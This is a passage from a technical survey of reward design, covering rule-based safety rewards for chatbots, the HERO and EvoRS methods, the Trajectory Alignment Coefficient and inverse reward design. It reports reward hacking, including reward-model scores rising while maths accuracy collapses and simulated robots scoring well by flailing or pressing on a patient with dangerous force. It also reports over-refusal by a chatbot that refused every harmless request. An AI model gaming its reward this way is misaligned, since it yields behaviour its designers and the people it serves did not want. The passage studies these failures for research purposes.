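The preference score alone ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order. Adding the rules corrects the order and puts each answer one point above the next, so the loss is zero.

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this order for other prompts, though. If the reward model gave another set of instructions a score of 5, their total would be 1 and they would beat the polite refusal. The refusal also loses if the original instructions are disguised and the grader gives them a probability of only 40%. The penalty is then 1.6, and the instructions win with a total of 0.4.

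The quality of the grader therefore matters a lot. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly on average, and the smallest 44%. For requests the chatbot should answer, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 1.5% of comparisons when it used the largest grader and 33% when it used the smallest.

### Rules compared with human safety feedback

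The human-feedback baseline used the same policy, but annotators applied it by rating four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Those ratings then became training data for the reward model. Researchers on the team assessed the final chatbots without knowing which was which:

| Training data or reward | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
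| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it counts needless refusals as heavily as unsafe content. The chatbot trained with the rules has the highest F1 score, but someone who cared mainly about safety would choose the one trained on human ratings. The rules chatbot leads the helpfulness-only chatbot by only 1.3 points, and the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The benefit of the rules is clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 86% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers as safe, compared with 95% with the rules and 99% with human ratings.

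After the first round of training, the human-baseline chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the data for harmless requests included a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up only about 1% of the comparisons. To fix this, Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals, but some imbalance may have remained, so human ratings might be able to do better than the baseline's 84.7%.

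Rules applied directly during training avoid this problem, because the chatbot loses reward whenever it refuses a harmless request. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, and suggest leaving those to human comparisons.

### Giving an automatic check priority

A program can often check a mathematical answer against a reference solution. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, a method that combines such a check, called a verifier, with a reward model. The reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its scores reflect mathematical correctness more than people's preferences.

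HERO never lets the reward model overrule the verifier. For each prompt, it splits the language model's answers into those that pass the check and those that fail, then rescales the reward-model scores within each group:

s = (score − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group + ε)

reward = −α + 2αs if the answer fails, or 1 − β + 2βs if it passes

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for harder ones. At 0.05, four answers might get these rewards:

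| Answer | Check | Reward-model score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 6 | 1.05 |
| B | Passes | 4 | 0.95 |
| C | Fails | 9 | 0.05 |
| D | Fails | 2 | −0.05 |

C has the highest reward-model score but stays far below both answers that passed. Adding 1 to the score of each passing answer would have left C in first place.

The scores within each group matter because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If all of them fail, the check alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but HERO still ranks them. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely.

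Tao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems of each kind. The table shows average accuracy, with GPT-4o marking the tests that are hard to check:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
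| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Verifier only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

On one of the hard-to-check tests, three weighted sums of the two signals scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the verifier alone (61.0), while HERO scored 73.2. HERO's average gains were mostly smaller with a second language model, OctoThinker-8B.

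### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats. Math-Verify, a popular library, accepted only 1.6% of the wrong answers but also only 38.6% of the right ones. For example, it rejected a correct list of numbers because they were in a different order from the reference.

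Under HERO, a correct answer that the verifier rejects gets a reward of at most α, while any answer the verifier accepts gets at least 1 − β. If the same prompt also produces accepted answers, training pushes the language model away from the rejected answer, however highly the reward model scores it.

Bayes' rule would often reach a different conclusion. In the same test, the reward model gave a score of at least 7 to 62.4% of right answers and 18.1% of wrong ones. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and the two tools make independent errors. If Math-Verify rejects it and the reward model scores it at 7 or more, the odds that it is right are:

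(0.614 / 0.984) × (0.624 / 0.181) ≈ 2.15

That is a probability of about 68%, yet HERO treats the answer as a failure.

If the verifier rejects every answer to a prompt, only the reward model's scores determine which ones training reinforces. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even a difference of 0.1 can have a large effect. This probably explains why training with HERO on hard-to-check problems did only slightly better than training with the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues had selected those problems because a verifier rejected the language model's answers.

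Relying entirely on the reward model is risky too. In a separate test on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 training steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. Even a verifier that rejects many right answers prevents much of this, because it seldom rewards wrong ones.

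### Editing the reward as the model changes

The rule weights and HERO's ranges stay fixed while the language model keeps changing, so the model may learn to exploit a reward that worked well at first. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated designer to revise the reward during training.

The reward is a graph. Some nodes score an answer against written criteria, and others combine those scores. Every five training steps the designer, a GPT-5.4 agent, reads recent answers and the scores each node gave them. If it finds a clear problem, it proposes several edits to the criteria, how a node scores answers or how the graph combines scores. The system rescores those answers under each edited reward and adopts the edit that best fixes the problem while leaving good answers' scores intact and still distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. If no edit helps, it keeps the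 current reward.

The scoring method can matter as much as the criteria. Li and colleagues collected 20 pieces of writing with faults such as invented authorities and scored them in three ways on a scale from 0 to 1. The pieces averaged 0.96 on a checklist, 0.71 on a general quality score, and 0.42 when the scorer deducted points for specific flaws. Adding "don't invent sources" to a quality score may therefore do little unless the penalty for inventing them is large enough.

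Qwen3-4B was trained on writing and on roleplay, and three other language models judged the results. EvoRS raised writing quality from 54.9 to 57.0, only about half a point above the best competing method. It raised roleplay quality from 60.9 to 65.7, while all four competing methods lowered it. EvoRS was also the only method that reduced reward hacking in writing, from 7.7% of answers to 6.5%. The others raised it to between 10% and 15%.

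Li and colleagues also took the final reward from an EvoRS run and used it from the start of a new one. Roleplay quality reached only 60.6, about the same as before training. The edits seem to have helped because they came at the right points in the language model's training, which is a problem for any plan to repair a reward once and reuse it.

EvoRS doesn't use human comparisons. A language model scores the answers, and the designer decides what counts as a problem. If both miss the same fault, just as a designer and a user might, the fault will continue to go unpenalized.

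### Which errors are worth repairing

Fixing every disagreement between a reward and people's judgements would take a lot of work, and some of them barely affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at this rate:

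probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

An error in the reward is usually benign if the reward is still below average, because training still makes the answer less likely. It is also benign if the language model almost never gives the answer. Scoring a bad answer above the best one is harmful and can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also be harmful if the model produces it more often than the best answer.

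An error in the reward can even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so training concentrates on the mediocre answer. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, training with the accurate reward can take arbitrarily longer to reach nearly the best performance than training with the inaccurate one.

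The proof covers a simplified language model with a single prompt and exact updates, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect. Each answer had to satisfy two constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and another gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easy one with the half-point reward but learn both with the stricter reward. Partial credit worked better in some cases, though, so starting difficulty alone doesn't determine which reward is better.

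HERO gives failed answers a kind of partial credit. In principle, this could leave a language model stuck on plausible wrong answers when right ones are rare. But Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failed answers helped more than ranking the ones that passed.

The most urgent errors to repair are those that give above-average scores to bad answers the language model already produces fairly often. Which errors these are depends on the model and on how long it trains. The guarantee for rare answers requires a starting probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

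Shang and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate reward models. They ignored ranking mistakes in which the worse answers still scored below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

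## Measuring how far a designed reward agrees with people's comparisons

Designers usually find out that a reward is wrong by training an agent and watching what it does. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight publications whose authors described their process. Because training is slow and expensive, a cheaper check is to score trajectories that people have already compared and count how often the designed reward ranks them the same way people did.

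### How experts get a simple reward wrong

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error with a task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

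Thirty experts each chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could. Even on this small grid, 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the agent maximises total reward over time.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, an expert assigns −1 to being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 to being only one of these, and 1 to being neither. If the food is six moves from the water, these reasonable-looking numbers give the agent more reward for staying at the water and never eating than for going back and forth. At the water it gets 0.5 on about nine steps out of ten and −1 on the other, for an average of 0.35. A round trip takes about 23 steps: ten of eating before thirst sets in, six to reach the water, one to drink and six to return.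 Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way back, it averages only 0.30.

The experts also fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm or settings they were using. In 68% of cases, another reward would have done worse in the expert's own set-up but better across a range of set-ups. Booth and colleagues found the same problem when they tested more than 5,000 rewards by computer. When they changed the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount on later rewards, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

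Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for inverse reward design. But fitting a reward to a particular learning algorithm also makes the reward harder to use as evidence of what the designer wants. Inverse reward design assumes that the reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. If the designer's agent never learned the reward's best policy, she approved of some other behaviour, and the robot would have to simulate her learning algorithm to work out which.

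### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn agreement into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs, or that the two are equal. The designed reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is then:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

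P is the number of pairs that the designed reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the designed reward, and Y is the number that only the person considers equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal. Without ties, it equals twice the share of pairs ranked the same way, minus one, so it carries the same information as the share that Preference-Based Reward Repair computes.

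Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car that can drive safely to its destination (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth policy drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%, for an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The designed reward therefore ranks this risky policy above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs. The designed reward orders five of them as people do and reverses one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

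A larger penalty for crashing fixes the reversal:

| Return for a crash | Average return of the risky policy | Pairs that agree | Reversed | Tied | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, although some reversals matter far more than others. A reward that put staying parked above driving safely and ranked everything else correctly would also score 0.67, but a car trained on it would always stay parked. In the original example, by contrast, driving safely still has the highest return.

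The coefficient has the advantage of not requiring the true reward. It also stays the same, as it should, when the designed reward is multiplied by a positive number.

### Two small studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. They gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and asked them to pick the better of two reward functions several times. Everyone worked under three conditions:

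| Information about the two rewards | Picked the reward that trained better agents | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements over the first condition were statistically significant. Most participants (73%) preferred the version with the plot because it showed them which trajectories the reward ranked incorrectly. Participants also chose faster with the coefficient, but that difference wasn't significant, and the comparison excludes the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

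The researchers generated the ranking of trajectories from the task's performance measure rather than asking an expert, and they used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The participants therefore had a score based on perfectly accurate comparisons, so the study doesn't show how they would have done if some comparisons had been wrong.

A follow-up study used a harder task and real human judgements. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers played the domain expert and compared pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. Five participants saw the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and the other six also saw the coefficient.

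Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. A second working reward in that group would have roughly doubled its average.

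Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly:

average of y · tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

Here G is a trajectory's return, y is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₂, and α controls how sharply the function switches between agreement and disagreement. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a single answer has limited influence, however badly it fits, whereas the penalty under the usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing with the size of the mismatch. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows, random mistakes don't change which reward is best, as long as the person is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. They also assume that at least one available reward fits all the correct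 answers. The first condition fails when people share a bias, and the second can fail when the available rewards leave out a feature that affects the correct answers.

### Filtering rewards before training

Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes 14 published methods in one framework. In most of them, a language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best one using feedback on the results. Because training takes a lot of compute, some methods discard weak candidates before training. One called CARD keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward scores the successful ones above the failed ones.

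*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose in a racing game. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from a short description of the goal. The system computes each function's agreement with stored preferences and keeps the five that agree most. It trains an agent on each, and GPT-4.1 watches the agents and compares every pair, which adds ten preferences to those stored. A person then comments on the winning agent, and the next round starts from that agent's reward function.

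The stored preferences come from an AI model. Ma and colleagues checked them against the judgements of ten people who knew the game. The model's preferences matched people's judgements 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79% of the time.

In three of ten runs, the final agent had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long period. A version that wrote and trained only one reward per round did so in one run of ten. The filter probably contributed little to this improvement, and a likelier explanation is that the full method trained five candidates and kept the best. Ma and colleagues tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent, and it was clearly better than guessing only with around 100 stored preferences. The runs had no stored preferences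 in the first round and only 30 by the last.

### When no weights fit all the answers

A low coefficient doesn't reveal whether better weights would help. If the reward is linear in known features, the comparisons can answer that too. A preference for A over B requires:

w · [φ(A) − φ(B)] > 0

This inequality rules out half of all possible weight vectors. Shi and Knox fit rewards by making such cuts, which leave every set of weights that fits the answers. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the idea to other feedback. Each demonstration or comparison limits the true reward to a set of candidates, and several pieces of feedback together limit it to the intersection of their sets.

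If the designed weights lie inside the region, they agree with every comparison. If they lie outside it but the region isn't empty, the designer can fix the disagreement by reweighting her existing features. If the region is empty, no weighting of those features fits all the comparisons.

Suppose a user rejects a shortcut across two tiles of lawn but accepts one across four, when each saves two minutes. Let t be the reward for each minute of travel and g the reward for each tile of grass. The first answer requires 2t − 2g > 0, and the second requires 4g − 2t > 0. Some weights satisfy both, such as t = 1.5 and g = 1, but these reward the robot for delay and for crossing grass. Any weights that satisfy both must reward delay, because doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives 2t > 0. If the designer's judgement that delay is bad (t < 0) is added as a third constraint, no weights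 satisfy all three.

This calculation also shows which statements conflict, so the designer knows what to ask about again. With more features and answers, a linear program can do the same.

An empty region doesn't prove that a feature is missing, though. Suppose the user rejects the two-tile shortcut on Monday and accepts the same one on Tuesday. The first answer requires t > g and the second requires g > t, so no weights satisfy both, even if time and grass are all the user cares about. One slip is enough. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 answers. (A prior predictive check, by contrast, allows for how often people slip.)

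Nor does a non-empty region show that the features are adequate, because a few answers are easy to fit. The spacecraft study had eight weights and showed participants 15 pairs. If a person had answered 15 such questions by flipping a coin, there would still be about a 60% chance that some weighting of eight features fitted every answer. With 40 questions, the chance falls to about one in 28,000. (Both figures come from a standard counting formula, which assumes that the feature differences don't line up in any special way.)

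Shi and Knox's procedure can't perform this test, because it leaves out any question that earlier answers have settled. To detect a conflict, a designer would have to ask some of those questions.

Their questions are also limited because they use invented trajectories, built to have particular feature values. If the designer of the delivery robot forgot about grass, the user might have to choose between "two minutes" and "four minutes" and would have no reason to mention the lawn. A video of the two routes would show the robot crossing the lawn, so the user could object.

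When many rewards fit the answers, Lazzati and Metelli choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose each minute lowers the reward by one unit, and the answers put the penalty for a grass tile between one and three units. A shortcut that crosses two grass tiles and saves three minutes is then at best one unit better than the path and at worst three units worse. If the robot has to pick one of the two, it should take the path, where it can lose at most one unit. If even that loss is unacceptable, the robot needs more feedback. The method assumes that the true reward is in the region of rewards that fit the answers, so it cannot choose an option if that region is empty.

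### Behaviour that nobody has compared

A reward can agree with every comparison and still produce terrible behaviour, because training favours high-scoring trajectories, including ones nobody has compared. Suppose the user compares four paved delivery routes that differ only in length and always prefers the shorter one. The time-only reward gets a coefficient of 1. A reward that added a bonus of five units for every tile of grass would also get 1, because none of the four routes crosses grass. After training, a robot using the first reward drives over the lawn, and one using the second might stay there all day. Comparing more paved routes would leave both coefficients at 1.

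Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing trajectories that differ a lot, which they collect from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200, which suggests that people don't have to rank many, at least on a small grid. But even a larger sample collected this way may omit behavior that an agent learns later. A designer can reduce this problem by adding trajectories from each newly trained policy and recomputing the coefficient.

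A policy can score well on a designed reward and still behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a study in which language models wrote the training rewards for simulated robots, and two of the paper's authors rated videos of the results. Of 67 policies trained for a humanoid robot, nine scored more than 75% on the separate reward function supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly when they should have walked or crawled. Policies that the researchers scripted to hop backwards or rock in place earned comparable scores.

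In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed a task correlated strongly with benchmark scores for simple arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly for tasks assisting a patient (0.36), partly because force is hard to see in a video. Someone comparing clips of the trained robot could therefore agree with the flawed reward, and the coefficient would be high even though the comparisons included the dangerous behaviour.

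## Tools that show designers the situations where their reward may fail

An agreement score can't reveal failures in behaviour that nobody has compared. Other tools choose what to show the designer next so that she might find such failures before anyone uses the robot.

### Choosing between two rewards that are both wrong

Inverse reward design (IRD) learns from the one reward the designer settles on. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues turn this into a series of smaller choices. The system offers a few candidate rewards, the designer picks the one that works best in the training environment, and the system updates its posterior over true rewards before choosing the next set.

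Their example is a flight-booking assistant. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight ("red-eye") flight. The best flight in the training environment is a $7 nonstop. She starts by penalising only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant switches to the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to penalise red-eyes, so the assistant books a cheap one on the next trip.

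IRD wouldn't assume that Alice is indifferent to red-eyes, but it also couldn't learn that she dislikes them, because the $7 flight is best either way. The active version offers her two rewards that ignore stops. One leads the assistant to the $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't book either, but she prefers the $8 flight, which suggests that avoiding a red-eye is worth at least $2 to her.

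To see how much more the system learns this way, suppose that Alice would pay either nothing or $3 to avoid a red-eye, and that the $6 and $8 flights each have one stop. At β = 1, picking the $7 flight from all three changes the odds between these two possibilities by less than 2%, while picking the $8 flight over the $6 one multiplies the odds of $3 by 6.1.

The system offers Alice the set of rewards with the highest mutual information, meaning the set whose answer it expects to learn the most from. Bıyık and colleagues use the same rule to choose trajectory comparisons. In both cases, the rule helps the system avoid questions that would be hard to answer.

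Offering a short list also removes most of the heavy computation in IRD. The probability of Alice's choice depends only on the rewards she could have picked, so the system sums over perhaps five options instead of every reward she could have written. It works out the behaviour for each candidate in advance, so it does no planning while she waits.

Mindermann and colleagues use a counting argument to show that questions about small sets of rewards can reveal more about a designer's preferences. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of ten possible rewards, her answer is one of ten possibilities. If she instead answers enough questions about pairs, she reveals her whole ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million.

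A long list of unfamiliar rewards may be hard to judge, so another proposal is to use feature queries. The system fixes most of the weights at values that make the question informative, and Alice sets the remaining one to three, perhaps with sliders. She can see the resulting behaviour as she adjusts them.

### Simulated answers to reward queries

The experiments used two domains. In one, the assistant chose from 100 flights with 20 random features each. In the other, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects, some "hot" (to approach) and some "cold" (to avoid). Most experiments started with a million possible true rewards. After each of 20 queries, the researchers planned with the posterior's mean in 100 new environments and measured regret.

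With randomly chosen queries, small sets of rewards led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question, because the system had not yet identified the best behaviour. Choosing queries by mutual information worked substantially better than choosing them at random. Building each set one reward at a time, from a pool of 100 candidates, did as well as searching over 10,000 random sets.

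The designer's options can be simpler than the rewards the system infers. In one test, the true reward contained hundreds of terms for interactions between features, but every reward in the queries was linear. The system still learned the true reward well because it learned from the behaviour that each option produced. When it was built on the false assumption that the true reward was also linear, it became very certain but still had high regret, so certainty is a poor signal for when to stop querying the designer.

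A simulated designer answered all of these queries, following the assumed observation model exactly, with the same β that the system used for inference. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that answers to larger sets would be as accurate as answers to smaller ones, which they call unrealistic.

A more basic limitation is that all the questions concern one training environment. If that environment has no red-eye flights, no choice among rewards there can reveal what Alice thinks of red-eyes. The researchers suggest designing new environments to deal with this.

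### Proposing an environment instead of a reward

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do this for a simulated car. In ordinary trial and error, the designer eventually meets an edge-case environment, where her reward goes wrong. Their tool tries to bring that encounter forward. It repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments she has seen.
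2. The tool treats this reward as evidence about the true one and updates its posterior, using the observation model from IRD.
3. It searches a large collection of possible environments and proposes the one from which it expects to learn most.
4. The designer watches her current reward in that environment and revises it if she dislikes the result.

What they ultimately want is good behaviour after deployment, but they can't optimise that directly because nobody knows in advance which environments the robot will meet. They aim instead to identify the true weights w, and score each candidate environment M by:

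f(M) = H(w | rewards so far) − average of H(w | rewards so far, her revised reward in M)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so f(M) is the expected drop in uncertainty about w. The tool considers only the next revision. To simplify the calculation, it samples a possible true reward from the posterior and treats it as the reward the designer would write. The update still uses only the behaviour that this reward produces in M, so the calculation doesn't assume that the true reward becomes known.

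Suppose the tool assigns equal probability to two rewards for the delivery robot, A and B, either of which the designer can write. Both subtract one unit per minute, and B also subtracts four units for crossing a lawn.

| Proposed environment | Best route under A | Best route under B | Information at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paved street | The street | The street | 0 bits |
| A lawn that saves two minutes | The lawn | The path | 0.47 bits |
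| A lawn that saves six minutes | The lawn | The lawn | 0 bits |

The tool starts with two equally likely rewards, so it can learn at most one bit. On the paved street, both rewards produce the same route, so the tool learns nothing from her revision about which is true. On the two-minute lawn, the routes differ. At β = 1, she writes the reward that matches her wishes 88% of the time, which gives the tool 0.47 bits. At β = 5, it gets almost exactly 1 bit.

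An environment scores well when the rewards that still seem plausible lead to different behaviour in it. The designer's current reward can match only one of those behaviours, so there's a fair chance that she will see it fail. Grass alone doesn't make an environment informative. The robot crosses the six-minute lawn under either reward, because the six minutes it saves outweigh the penalty of four.

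β also decides how much the stakes count. If each reward favours its own route by only a tenth of a unit, the environment is worth 0.002 bits at β = 1. At β = 100, it is worth nearly a full bit, as much as an environment where the wrong reward causes a crash. He and Dragan use β = 1 for inference, so trivial disagreements have little influence.

### Tracking the posterior through several revisions

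The tool can't store a probability for every possible weight vector, so it uses a particle filter, which represents the posterior with a set of sample weight vectors called particles. The experiments used 500 particles. When the designer revises her reward, the tool scores each particle by how probable her revision would be if that particle were the true weight vector. It then draws 500 new particles in proportion to those scores.

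If half the particles are A and half are B, and the designer adds the grass penalty after seeing the two-minute lawn, the new set contains about 440 copies of B and 60 of A. Resampling only copies existing particles, so unless one of them starts near the true weights, more revisions won't bring the set any closer to those weights.

The designer can revise her reward in two ways. In joint mode, she writes one reward that works in every environment so far. In independent mode, she writes a reward for the new environment only, which Ratner and colleagues had earlier found easier.

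Joint mode gives the designer a single formula that she can inspect and use, but it makes the questionable assumption that each new reward is independent of her previous ones. Each update multiplies in the likelihood of her reward across all the environments, so after four revisions her behaviour in the first environment has counted four times, although she may just have kept the weights that already worked there. Independent mode counts each environment once, but her latest formula may fail in every earlier environment, so the robot has to rely on the posterior.

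Sometimes changing the weights cannot fix the failure. For example, if the robot has no feature for grass, the designer can add one when she sees the robot cross the lawn. Her new reward then has one more weight than her old ones, so the tool has to infer a new posterior over the longer list of weights. To do this, it measures grass in all the earlier environments and computes how the robot would have behaved there under each old reward.

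Earlier tests on paved streets correctly leave the weight on grass undetermined. If the robot crossed a lawn in an earlier test while the designer was watching its speed, however, the recalculation treats her lack of objection as mild evidence that grass is fine. He and Dragan describe this procedure in an appendix, but their experiments use the same six features throughout.

### A car merging to the left

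In those experiments, a car on a three-lane motorway has to reach the left lane while avoiding two traffic cones and two other cars that drive at constant speed. Its reward combines deviation from a target speed, control effort, distance from the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and driving outside the fences. Moving the cars and cones gives about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. The other cars tend to start closer in the deployment set.

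He and Dragan compared their tool with two simpler methods, picking the next environment at random and picking the most difficult one. They defined difficulty as the sum of 1/distance over all the cars and cones, so a crowded road counts as hard.

The comparison was repeated with simulated designers from six random starting environments. Mutual information led to lower regret in deployment than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05). Planning with the posterior mean also did better than following the designer's latest reward function literally.

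The tool used a β of 1, but the simulated designers were less reliable, with a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments. The method therefore tolerated a large error in β, at least when the designer's mistakes were random.

To check whether the proposed environments were edge cases, the researchers divided the regret in each one by the average regret in deployment. Environments chosen by mutual information had the highest ratios. Some of them looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

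Scenes of crowded roads worked less well because they tended to repeat the same problem. Once the designer had dealt with dense traffic, the car usually behaved properly in other dense scenes too.

### Fourteen experts and seven tests

The second study used 14 robotics experts instead of a simulation, and they took part over Zoom. They had 10 minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments, in varying order.

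Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers couldn't measure regret. Instead, they counted violations of seven rules that weren't used in the rewards: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard, hitting another car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane while merging. Each rule is either broken or not at each time step, and the score is the total number of violations.

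Rewards designed with mutual information caused the fewest violations on average in deployment. The experts also watched the behaviour their current reward produced in each proposed environment and rated it on a seven-point scale. They rated the behaviour worse in environments proposed using mutual information than in those proposed using the difficulty measure.

Searching for environments with many violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would overlook near misses because a count of violations doesn't show how close a car came to crashing. If the collision rule applies below one metre, a car that passes another at 1.1 metres has no violations, just like a car that leaves ten metres.

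The posterior can treat the two cases very differently. Under one plausible reward, the car may squeeze through the gap to save two seconds, while under another it waits. Neither action breaks a rule, but the tool learns from the designer's reaction how much she values distance. In three of the examples that the experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

Rules also miss trade-offs. Tailgating is usually bad driving but breaks none of the seven rules. Braking very hard breaks the comfort rule, even when it's the right response to an accident ahead.

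The same weakness affects the study's results. If a reward made the car leave more space without changing how often it crashed, the violation count would stay the same. The count may therefore understate what the tool achieved or miss bad driving that remained. The 14 experts also all came from the researchers' institution and knew far more about robot rewards than most people who might use such a tool.

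### What the search can miss

For each proposal, the tool samples 64 candidate environments and works out what the car would do in each under all 500 particles, which makes 32,000 planning problems. This took about four minutes because the car's dynamics are simple enough to compute hundreds of trajectories at once. Planning them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. The direct approach would be impractical if each behaviour required training a new policy by reinforcement learning, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

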